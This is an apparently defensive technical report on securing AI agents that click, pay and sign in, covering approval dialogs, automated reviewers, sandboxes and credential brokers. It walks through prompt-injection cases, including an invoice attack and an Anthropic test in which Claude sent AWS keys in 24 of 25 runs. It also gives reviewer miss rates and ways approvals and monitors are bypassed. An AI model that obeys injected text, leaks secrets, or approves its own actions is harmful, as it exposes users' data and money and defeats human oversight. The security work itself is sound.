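OpenAI's API can also require a pause. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* describes three safety checks in the preview tool. One looks for malicious instructions in the screenshot. The other two use the address of the current page to flag a site that seems irrelevant to the conversation or is sensitive, and they work only if the application supplies the address, which is optional. When a check finds a problem, the model's next call includes a "pending safety check", which the application must acknowledge in its next request to continue.

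That requirement does not by itself prevent the click. The application sends the acknowledgement with the screenshot it takes after the action, so an application that clicks before asking the person has already made the payment by the time they answer. To prevent this, the application has to wait for the person's answer before it acts.

The starter code in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledges every check automatically. Steel advises developers to turn this off in production and require human approval for each check. If they leave it on, the agent continues even after a warning about malicious instructions. The API receives the same acknowledgement whether a person or the code accepted the warning.

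Developers have a reason to leave it on, because an unacknowledged check halts the agent with an error. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer automating Windows asks how to ignore the error. One warning in the thread was about malicious instructions.

Microsoft's sample code asks the user before acting, but it doesn't show the most important information, the click, until the user has agreed. Before asking, it prints a summary of the model's reasoning and the warning.

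A safety warning is less specific when the model returns actions in a batch. Microsoft's *Computerverwendung in Azure OpenAI (klassisch)* shows a GPT-5.4 response with a single safety-check field for the whole list of actions, so a warning would not identify the payment click. OpenAI's current sample stops if a check is pending.

The absence of a safety check is not permission to act. In another forum thread, *How to Acknowledge "Confirming action with user"*, the model generated a message about confirming an action with the user when no check was pending, and the developer could not find a way to answer. The model's questions and the API's checks are separate mechanisms, so an application that relies on only one of them will sometimes fail to ask the user for approval.

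### Approval requests for other tools

When a model uses a remote MCP server through OpenAI's API, OpenAI's servers make the call, so the developer's code cannot intercept it. By default, OpenAI sends the application an approval request containing the tool's name and arguments, and waits. Each approval covers one call. A developer can waive approval for particular tools, or for a whole server by setting `require_approval` to "never", much like Gemini CLI's "trust" setting. Code that approves every request automatically has the same effect, and the application cannot stop a call after approving it.

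Anthropic's software kit for building agents can pass a proposed tool call to a function in the application, which can show the user the exact input in a dialog. But Anthropic notes that this happens only if no earlier step in the permission process has approved the call. A broad approval rule that a developer added for convenience can therefore keep the dialog from appearing.

### What a sound approval requires

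The application has to decide when to require approval, because a model that treats an attacker's instruction as the clerk's may not request confirmation. OpenAI publishes text about when to ask for confirmation that developers can add to a model's instructions, but says such instructions do not replace controls in the application.

The approval dialog should show the real recipient, amount and data from the pending call, because a misleading description can lead a person to approve an action they would have refused. OpenAI recommends stating what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why. Software can supply the first two, but the reason usually comes from the model, so the dialog should label it as the agent's explanation or omit it.

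When the agent pays by clicking, the application has to read the account number and amount from the payment form or, as ceLLMate does, from the web request the click would send. A simpler design blocks clicks on "Pay now" and gives the agent a payment tool that takes the supplier, account and amount as arguments.

Consent should cover that call alone. When the dialog opens, the application can record

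c = (tool, arguments, site, target button, values on the form)

and run the action only if the approval is recent and unused, and

c at approval = c at execution

If the amount changes while the clerk is reading, her approval no longer counts and the application asks again. OpenAI's sample for a parcel-pickup page includes a small version of this rule. It checks that a click falls on the permitted control, then checks again just before clicking in case the page has changed.

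The approval dialog must appear where the agent cannot operate it, such as on the clerk's phone or on a computer that the agent's virtual machine cannot reach. If the dialog opens on the desktop the agent controls, the agent can click "Approve" itself. The agent also must not be able to change the approval rules or start a process that ignores them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another Codex session with approvals turned off.

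### The clerk's decision on the invoice

In the original invoice attack, the model requests the customer records and then tries to send them to the attacker's address. If the approval dialog is based on the pending call, the clerk sees the unfamiliar host and the records, and she has good reason to refuse because she asked only for a ledger entry. A dialog based on the model's summary might instead describe the transfer as part of completing a supplier's verification.

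If the model has encoded the customer records in the address, the address may look meaningless to the clerk. ChatGPT's link warnings have the same problem. The application can still warn her that the model has just read customer records and is now trying to contact an outside server. Instructions in the photograph don't count as her permission, even though she uploaded it, because OpenAI treats instructions in uploaded documents as third-party content.

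A false bank account is harder to catch this way because the dialog would show the account number from the pending payment, which would match the one on the invoice. The clerk needs information from another source to judge the payment. For example, the application could look up the supplier and show that all previous payments went to a different account.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and consequence

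OpenAI divides risky actions into three levels. Only the user may complete the last step of a password change or bypass a browser's safety warning. The agent must ask for approval immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a financial transaction or changes account permissions. For other actions, such as uploading a file or logging in to a site the user named, permission in the original request is enough.

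Anthropic recommends human confirmation for decisions with meaningful real-world consequences and for any action that requires consent, including accepting cookies. Asking about cookies would interrupt the user on many websites, usually over something minor.

A firm can sort its own actions by whether it can undo them and how much harm they could do first:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Possible harm | Decision |
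|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft entry | Yes | Small | Run |
| Send a standard receipt to an address on file | No | Small | Allow in advance |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Large | Ask |
| Pay a supplier | Often not | Large | Ask, or allow within set limits |
| Send customer records to an unknown host | No | Large | Refuse |
| Change the bank password | Yes, unless locked out | Large | Hand over to the clerk |

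Sorting actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Reading a customer record and opening a web page may each be harmless, but together they can leak the record. OpenAI suggests splitting a task that needs both into two requests to the model. The first can search the web but has no access to customer records. The second receives the relevant public facts and can search the records but not the web. This protects the records without asking anyone for approval.

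### How often people accept

The main objection to approval steps is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

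Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention, though some of it may reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%). The human testers caught six of the 116 it allowed. Adding a tired human reviewer would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked by less than one percentage point.

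The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A clerk might check a payment from her employer's account more carefully than a tester checks a shell command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that did better. Even so, a catch rate this low is strong evidence against relying on frequent approval prompts.

Prompts also lead people to disable the protection. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or another language, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off entirely. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules for Python among Codex users at OpenAI.

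Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have disliked the approach rather than seen a danger, but they evidently read the plans. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms users understand. This suggests that users should approve a payment as a whole rather than each click and keystroke that leads to it.

### Reducing the number of prompts

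Sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts by letting the agent act freely where it can do little harm. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. Without further automation, people would have had to answer prompts for the other 720.

A sandbox works well for programming because an agent can edit and test files in isolation. It helps less with the invoice, since a payment has to reach the real bank. Anthropic adds that sandboxes take effort to maintain because each new capability needs configuring, and because access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

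A user can approve routine actions outside the sandbox in advance, within limits. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide for Codex users, Codex asks for permission before it uses an application on the user's computer, and the user can choose "Always allow". This permission is very broad for a browser, because the same browser opens both the supplier's portal and the bank's website.

The accounts firm could write a narrower rule that allows payments without approval of up to $2,000 to a supplier's existing account, with a daily limit of $10,000. The rule is deterministic, and it would not allow a payment to a false account number on an invoice. It is looser than OpenAI's advice to confirm every financial transaction. The firm would accept some risk of paying a false invoice from a genuine supplier in return for fewer approval prompts.

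The clerk could also approve several payments together. OpenAI recommends grouping risky actions into one confirmation if they are imminent and well defined. The dialog could list 12 payments with their accounts and amounts, and her approval would no longer be valid if any of them changed.

In automated review, another model approves or denies each action. In the OpenAI example, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions outside the sandbox. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people answered three questions instead of 720. If all seven denied actions were dangerous and people caught them at the rate in Anthropic's study, someone answering all 720 prompts would have stopped about one of them.

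Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like Chrome's critic, it does not read web pages. It also does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage then examines them.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

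| | Ordinary actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic reduce the miss rate from 12% to 7% in later tests with artificial attacks.

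OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of those involving three kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it and do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

These results come mainly from programming agents, and a reviewer can usually tell from their commands what the commands will do. For a reviewer to assess a click, the application would have to add the button's name and the form's values, taken from the page itself.

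Anthropic has nevertheless decided to replace most approval prompts with automated review. It made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The accounts firm can limit its approval prompts in the same way. If five of the 200 invoices it pays each month name a new bank account, its rule for existing accounts could cut the clerk's prompts from 200 to about five, plus any for unusually large payments. She would then have time to call each of those suppliers on the number already on file.

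## Passwords and keys: letting an agent sign in without seeing the secret

An agent that pays invoices through a bank's website has to sign in there, so someone has to supply the password. The simplest way is to tell the model. But anything in a model's context can end up in a tool call, and an injected instruction could then send the password to a stranger. A model cannot repeat a secret it never received. Credential isolation applies this principle by keeping passwords, keys and tokens where the model can neither read nor repeat them. (A token here is a string that a service issues to a program and accepts in place of a password.)

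### A password in the prompt

When a computer-use agent has to log in, Anthropic advises developers to put the username and password in the prompt, inside tags such as "robot_credentials". It also warns that letting the agent use applications that require a login raises the risk of harm from prompt injection. The tags help the model find the credentials, but they don't restrict where it can type them. The model could type a bank password into a convincing copy of the bank's login page as easily as into the real one.

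A password in the prompt can also end up in the application's log. To enter the password, the model writes a "type" request that contains it, and Anthropic's sample logging function records the parameters of every action. An application that uses that function as published therefore logs the password in plain text, where a colleague or another agent might later read it.

This arrangement is reasonable for a test account with nothing in it. For real work, a firm could limit the damage by creating a separate account for the agent, so that a thief could do only what that account allows.

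### Chrome's password manager

Chrome can enter a saved password itself once the user confirms, so the model only has to reach the login page. Parker says the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

Password managers normally offer a login only on the site where the user saved it. They compare addresses, so they won't offer a bank login on a copy of the bank's page at another address, however convincing the copy is. The agent can't type the password there either, because it doesn't have it.

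Once the browser fills in the password, though, the password is on the page. Many login forms have a "show password" button, which usually works by turning the password field into an ordinary text box. Gemini in Chrome could read such boxes in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, so an injected instruction to click that button might expose the password. Parker does not say whether Chrome prevents this. Submitting the form immediately after filling it would leave less time for such a click.

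### Adding the key after the model has written the request

Programs usually identify themselves to other programs by including a key or token in each request, not by filling in a login form. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends using a proxy (a credential broker) outside the agent's environment to add the secret to outgoing requests.

OpenAI offers one for agents that run in its hosted sandboxes. Its example uses GitHub, where programmers store and share code:

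1. The developer stores a GitHub token in a "vault" outside the sandbox and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it.
2. OpenAI gives the sandbox a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which contains a meaningless placeholder.
3. The model writes a command that requests `https://api.github.com/user` and puts the variable in a header, a part of the request that carries details such as the sender's identity.
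4. The sandbox runs the command, and the request leaves with the placeholder in it.
5. The broker finds the host on the token's list, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. GitHub accepts the token and returns the account's details.

If an injected instruction makes the model print the variable, the output is only the placeholder.

OpenAI uses two lists of hosts. One sets which hosts the sandbox may contact, and the other sets which of them may receive the secret. The broker accepts only exact host names for the secret, so a developer cannot expose it to a whole domain with a wildcard. Four requests show what these checks do:

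| Request | Does it leave the sandbox? | What the host receives |
|---|---|---|
| Read the account at `api.github.com` | Yes | The real token |
| Send the same header to an unlisted host | No | Nothing |
| Send it to a host on the first list only | Yes | The placeholder |
| Delete a project at `api.github.com` | Yes | The real token |

The last request passes both host checks, and GitHub will delete the project if the token permits it. Keeping the token from the model doesn't prevent this, because the broker acts as a confused deputy and uses the token on the attacker's behalf. The broker therefore has to check the action as well as the destination.

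Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that handled GitHub sign-in for Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud. The sandbox held a limited credential that identified it to the proxy. When Claude uploaded code, the proxy verified that credential and checked the contents of the operation, for instance that the upload went only to the branch (a separate line of work within a project) set for that session. The proxy attached the real GitHub token only after these checks passed.

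Anthropic's current documentation describes a smaller role for the proxy. The proxy still blocks attempts to delete branches or to upload anything other than a branch, but GitHub's rules for the project determine which branches a session may change. A rule that the connected account can bypass does not stop the session, so an administrator who connects her own account may also give the agent her exemptions.

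For the accounts firm, a broker could add the ledger key to requests that create draft entries and reject requests that change a supplier's bank details. The broker has to read the requests to do this, and they are normally encrypted, so the agent's environment must trust a certificate that lets the broker decrypt them. The firm also has to block any other route to the network, because some programs ignore proxy settings.

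Anthropic suggests a custom tool as an alternative. A "create draft entry" tool could run outside the sandbox, hold the ledger key and accept only the fields of an entry. The agent would have no general way to send requests to the ledger, so the firm would not need to decrypt or classify such requests.

### How a hidden key can still leak

A broker can put the secret in the wrong part of a request. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a system much like OpenAI's. The developer can choose whether the proxy replaces the placeholder in the headers, the body or both, and the default is both. With that default, an injected instruction could make the agent post the placeholder as a comment on a permitted service, and the proxy would replace it with the real key, making the key public. Anthropic describes replacement in headers alone as the narrower setting, and most services accept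 a key there.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the same difference within one product, a sandbox for coding agents. For standard services, a proxy on the user's computer overwrites the login header. For "custom secrets", an experimental feature, the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to a permitted host.

A service's reply can also expose a key. In an example from OpenAI's *Shell*, the model sends a dummy key to httpbin.org, a testing service that returns the headers it receives, and reports the result. A real key would come back the same way unless something removed it. OpenAI says that raw secrets do not appear in the model's context, but the only step it describes is adding them to outgoing requests. Anthropic states that it replaces placeholders with secrets only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges a stored secret for a temporary session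 token, that token arrives in the sandbox unhidden. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

Placeholders don't work for services that require a signature, which the program computes from the key and the request, because a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Docker handles one such case, SSH keys, by forwarding signature requests to a program on the user's computer. Processes in the sandbox cannot read or copy the key, but a hijacked agent could still request signatures until the session ended.

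### A desktop without the key

The program that calls the model needs an API key, and an agent that can search the same computer might find it. OpenAI's sample of an isolated desktop keeps the key separate from the agent. A program on the developer's computer (the host) reads the key and calls the model. The model operates a Linux desktop in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, where it has to type a short delivery note into a text editor and save it.

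The desktop has no host files, credentials, or Docker socket. Programs control Docker through this socket, and a program that can use it can usually start another container with the host's files inside. Mounting the socket would therefore undo the separation between the desktop and the host. If an instruction displayed on the desktop told the agent to reveal the API key, the agent would find no key there.

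The sample also keeps the desktop on an internal network, and its host program accepts only the fixed note and the commands to select all and save. The sample's weak point is that the viewer the developer uses to watch the desktop has no password, so anyone else using the same computer can open it. OpenAI recommends the sample only for a trusted machine with a single user.

When only the browser runs separately, it still inherits environment variables from the program that starts it, and developers often store keys in those variables. OpenAI therefore recommends starting the browser with no environment variables.

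### A signed-in session needs no password

After a login, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request instead of the password. If the photographed invoice leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details in a ledger where the agent is already signed in, hiding the password doesn't prevent the change, because the ledger receives a valid request from a valid user.

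Access to a signed-in mailbox is especially powerful because the agent could use it to get into other accounts. It could ask another site to reset the clerk's password, open the link that arrives by email and choose a new password, even though neither the agent nor the attacker ever had the old one.

A separate browser profile reduces this authority. Each profile has its own cookies and saved passwords, so the firm can give the agent one that is signed in only to the ledger. If the agent were then told to open the clerk's email, it would reach a login page. Unlike Chrome's origin sets, this protection doesn't depend on a model to decide which sites are relevant. However, it means extra logins for the clerk, and it doesn't limit what the agent does in the ledger. To limit that, the firm needs to restrict the agent's ledger account, for example by letting it prepare payments but not release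 them.

Tokens can be narrow in the same way, and they can also expire. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the keychain, the computer's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine that runs Claude's code gets a token with reduced permissions for that session, and revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own access.

Expiry mainly limits later use. If someone steals a token at a random moment in a lifetime of length T, the token has on average

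T / 2

left to run. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day one. An automated attack needs only seconds, however, and an injected instruction acts during the session, while the token is valid. Narrow permissions are the better protection against immediate harm.

OpenAI applies a similar limit to unlocking a whole computer. Codex can unlock a user's Mac to continue a task, but each authorisation is brief and allows only one unlock attempt. The software covers every display while the Mac is unlocked and locks the Mac again if someone touches the keyboard or mouse.

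A thief who has copied a token can keep using it until it expires or the service that issued it, such as GitHub, cancels it, so deleting the token from OpenAI's or Anthropic's vault is not enough after a leak. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault also doesn't stop a running session, and a replacement reaches only new sessions. Anthropic's vaults re-read credentials periodically, so a deletion also affects sessions already running.

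### Secrets on the screen

A computer-use agent receives whatever its screenshots show, which may include a one-time code in a notification, a recovery link in an email or a new API key that a service displays only once. A broker cannot hide these secrets, because they reach the model as pixels. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep sensitive apps closed unless the task needs them.

An agent in OpenClaw can ask for a secret by name and give a reason. The user types the value into a masked prompt, and the software saves it directly, so it never enters the chat or the model's context. This does not protect a secret that is already on the screen.

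When a secret appears on screen, the application has to cover it before sending the screenshot. In a browser, it can use the page's structure to find password fields and paint over them. That doesn't work for a login code in the text of an email, which has no field of its own. A rule that hides every six-digit number would catch most login codes, but it would also hide many invoice numbers.

Secrets have to be masked before a screenshot reaches the model because they are hard to remove later. Applications commonly resend earlier screenshots with each request, and Anthropic advises against removing old ones when using its newest models, because that invalidates the reasoning that followed. A login code would probably expire within minutes, but an API key might remain valid, and in the context, for the rest of a long task.

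The clerk can also log in herself while the agent is paused and takes no screenshots. She returns control once the code is off the screen. This is practical for a once-a-day login, though the agent can then do anything the signed-in session allows.

### Anthropic's test with stolen credentials

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports a February test in which Claude Code had access to real secrets. A researcher on an internal security exercise emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions but included a step instructing Claude to read the file where Amazon's command-line tools keep access keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

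The rate applies to one prompt, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as low as about 80%. It does not measure how often Claude obeys a stranger's text in a web page or a picture. In the same article, Anthropic gives a success rate of about 0.1% for single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The main difference between the two cases is who appeared to give the instruction. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and in the first case the user had pasted in the request herself. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

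The test involved no image, but a clerk who uploads a poisoned invoice likewise passes on a stranger's instruction in her own message. The prompt could also have spread further, because staff shared it on Slack, where some of Anthropic's internal agents read messages. They added a marker to the thread that would reveal whether an agent had picked it up.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. A file boundary would have stopped the agent from reading the keys, and a network control would have blocked the transfer whatever the user intended. An agent needs both controls. If its network access is open, it can send out any secret left inside its folder. Anthropic also warns that a hijacked agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

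Ordinary file permissions keep other users away from a key file, but an agent that runs under the employee's account can open any file she can. Restricting the agent to a project folder is better, although such folders often contain secrets too. Anthropic's list of files to remove before sharing a folder includes private keys and `.env` files, which commonly hold API keys and database passwords. Making the folder read-only doesn't help, because an agent that can read a key can copy it.

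Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* blocks three ways an agent could read the same keys. A wrapper removes them from the environment variables, a sandbox stops shell commands from reading files outside the project, and a permission rule restricts the agent's own file-reading tools. The permission rule is necessary because the sandbox applies only to shell commands.

An outside report about Claude Cowork showed that the network control needs the same care. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network control allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The attacker didn't steal a password or key, so hiding the user's credentials could not have prevented the upload.

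Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that machine's session token. The check has to happen there because the servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. A broker that always overwrites the login header, as Docker's does for standard services, should also stop this attack, because the files would go to the user's own account.
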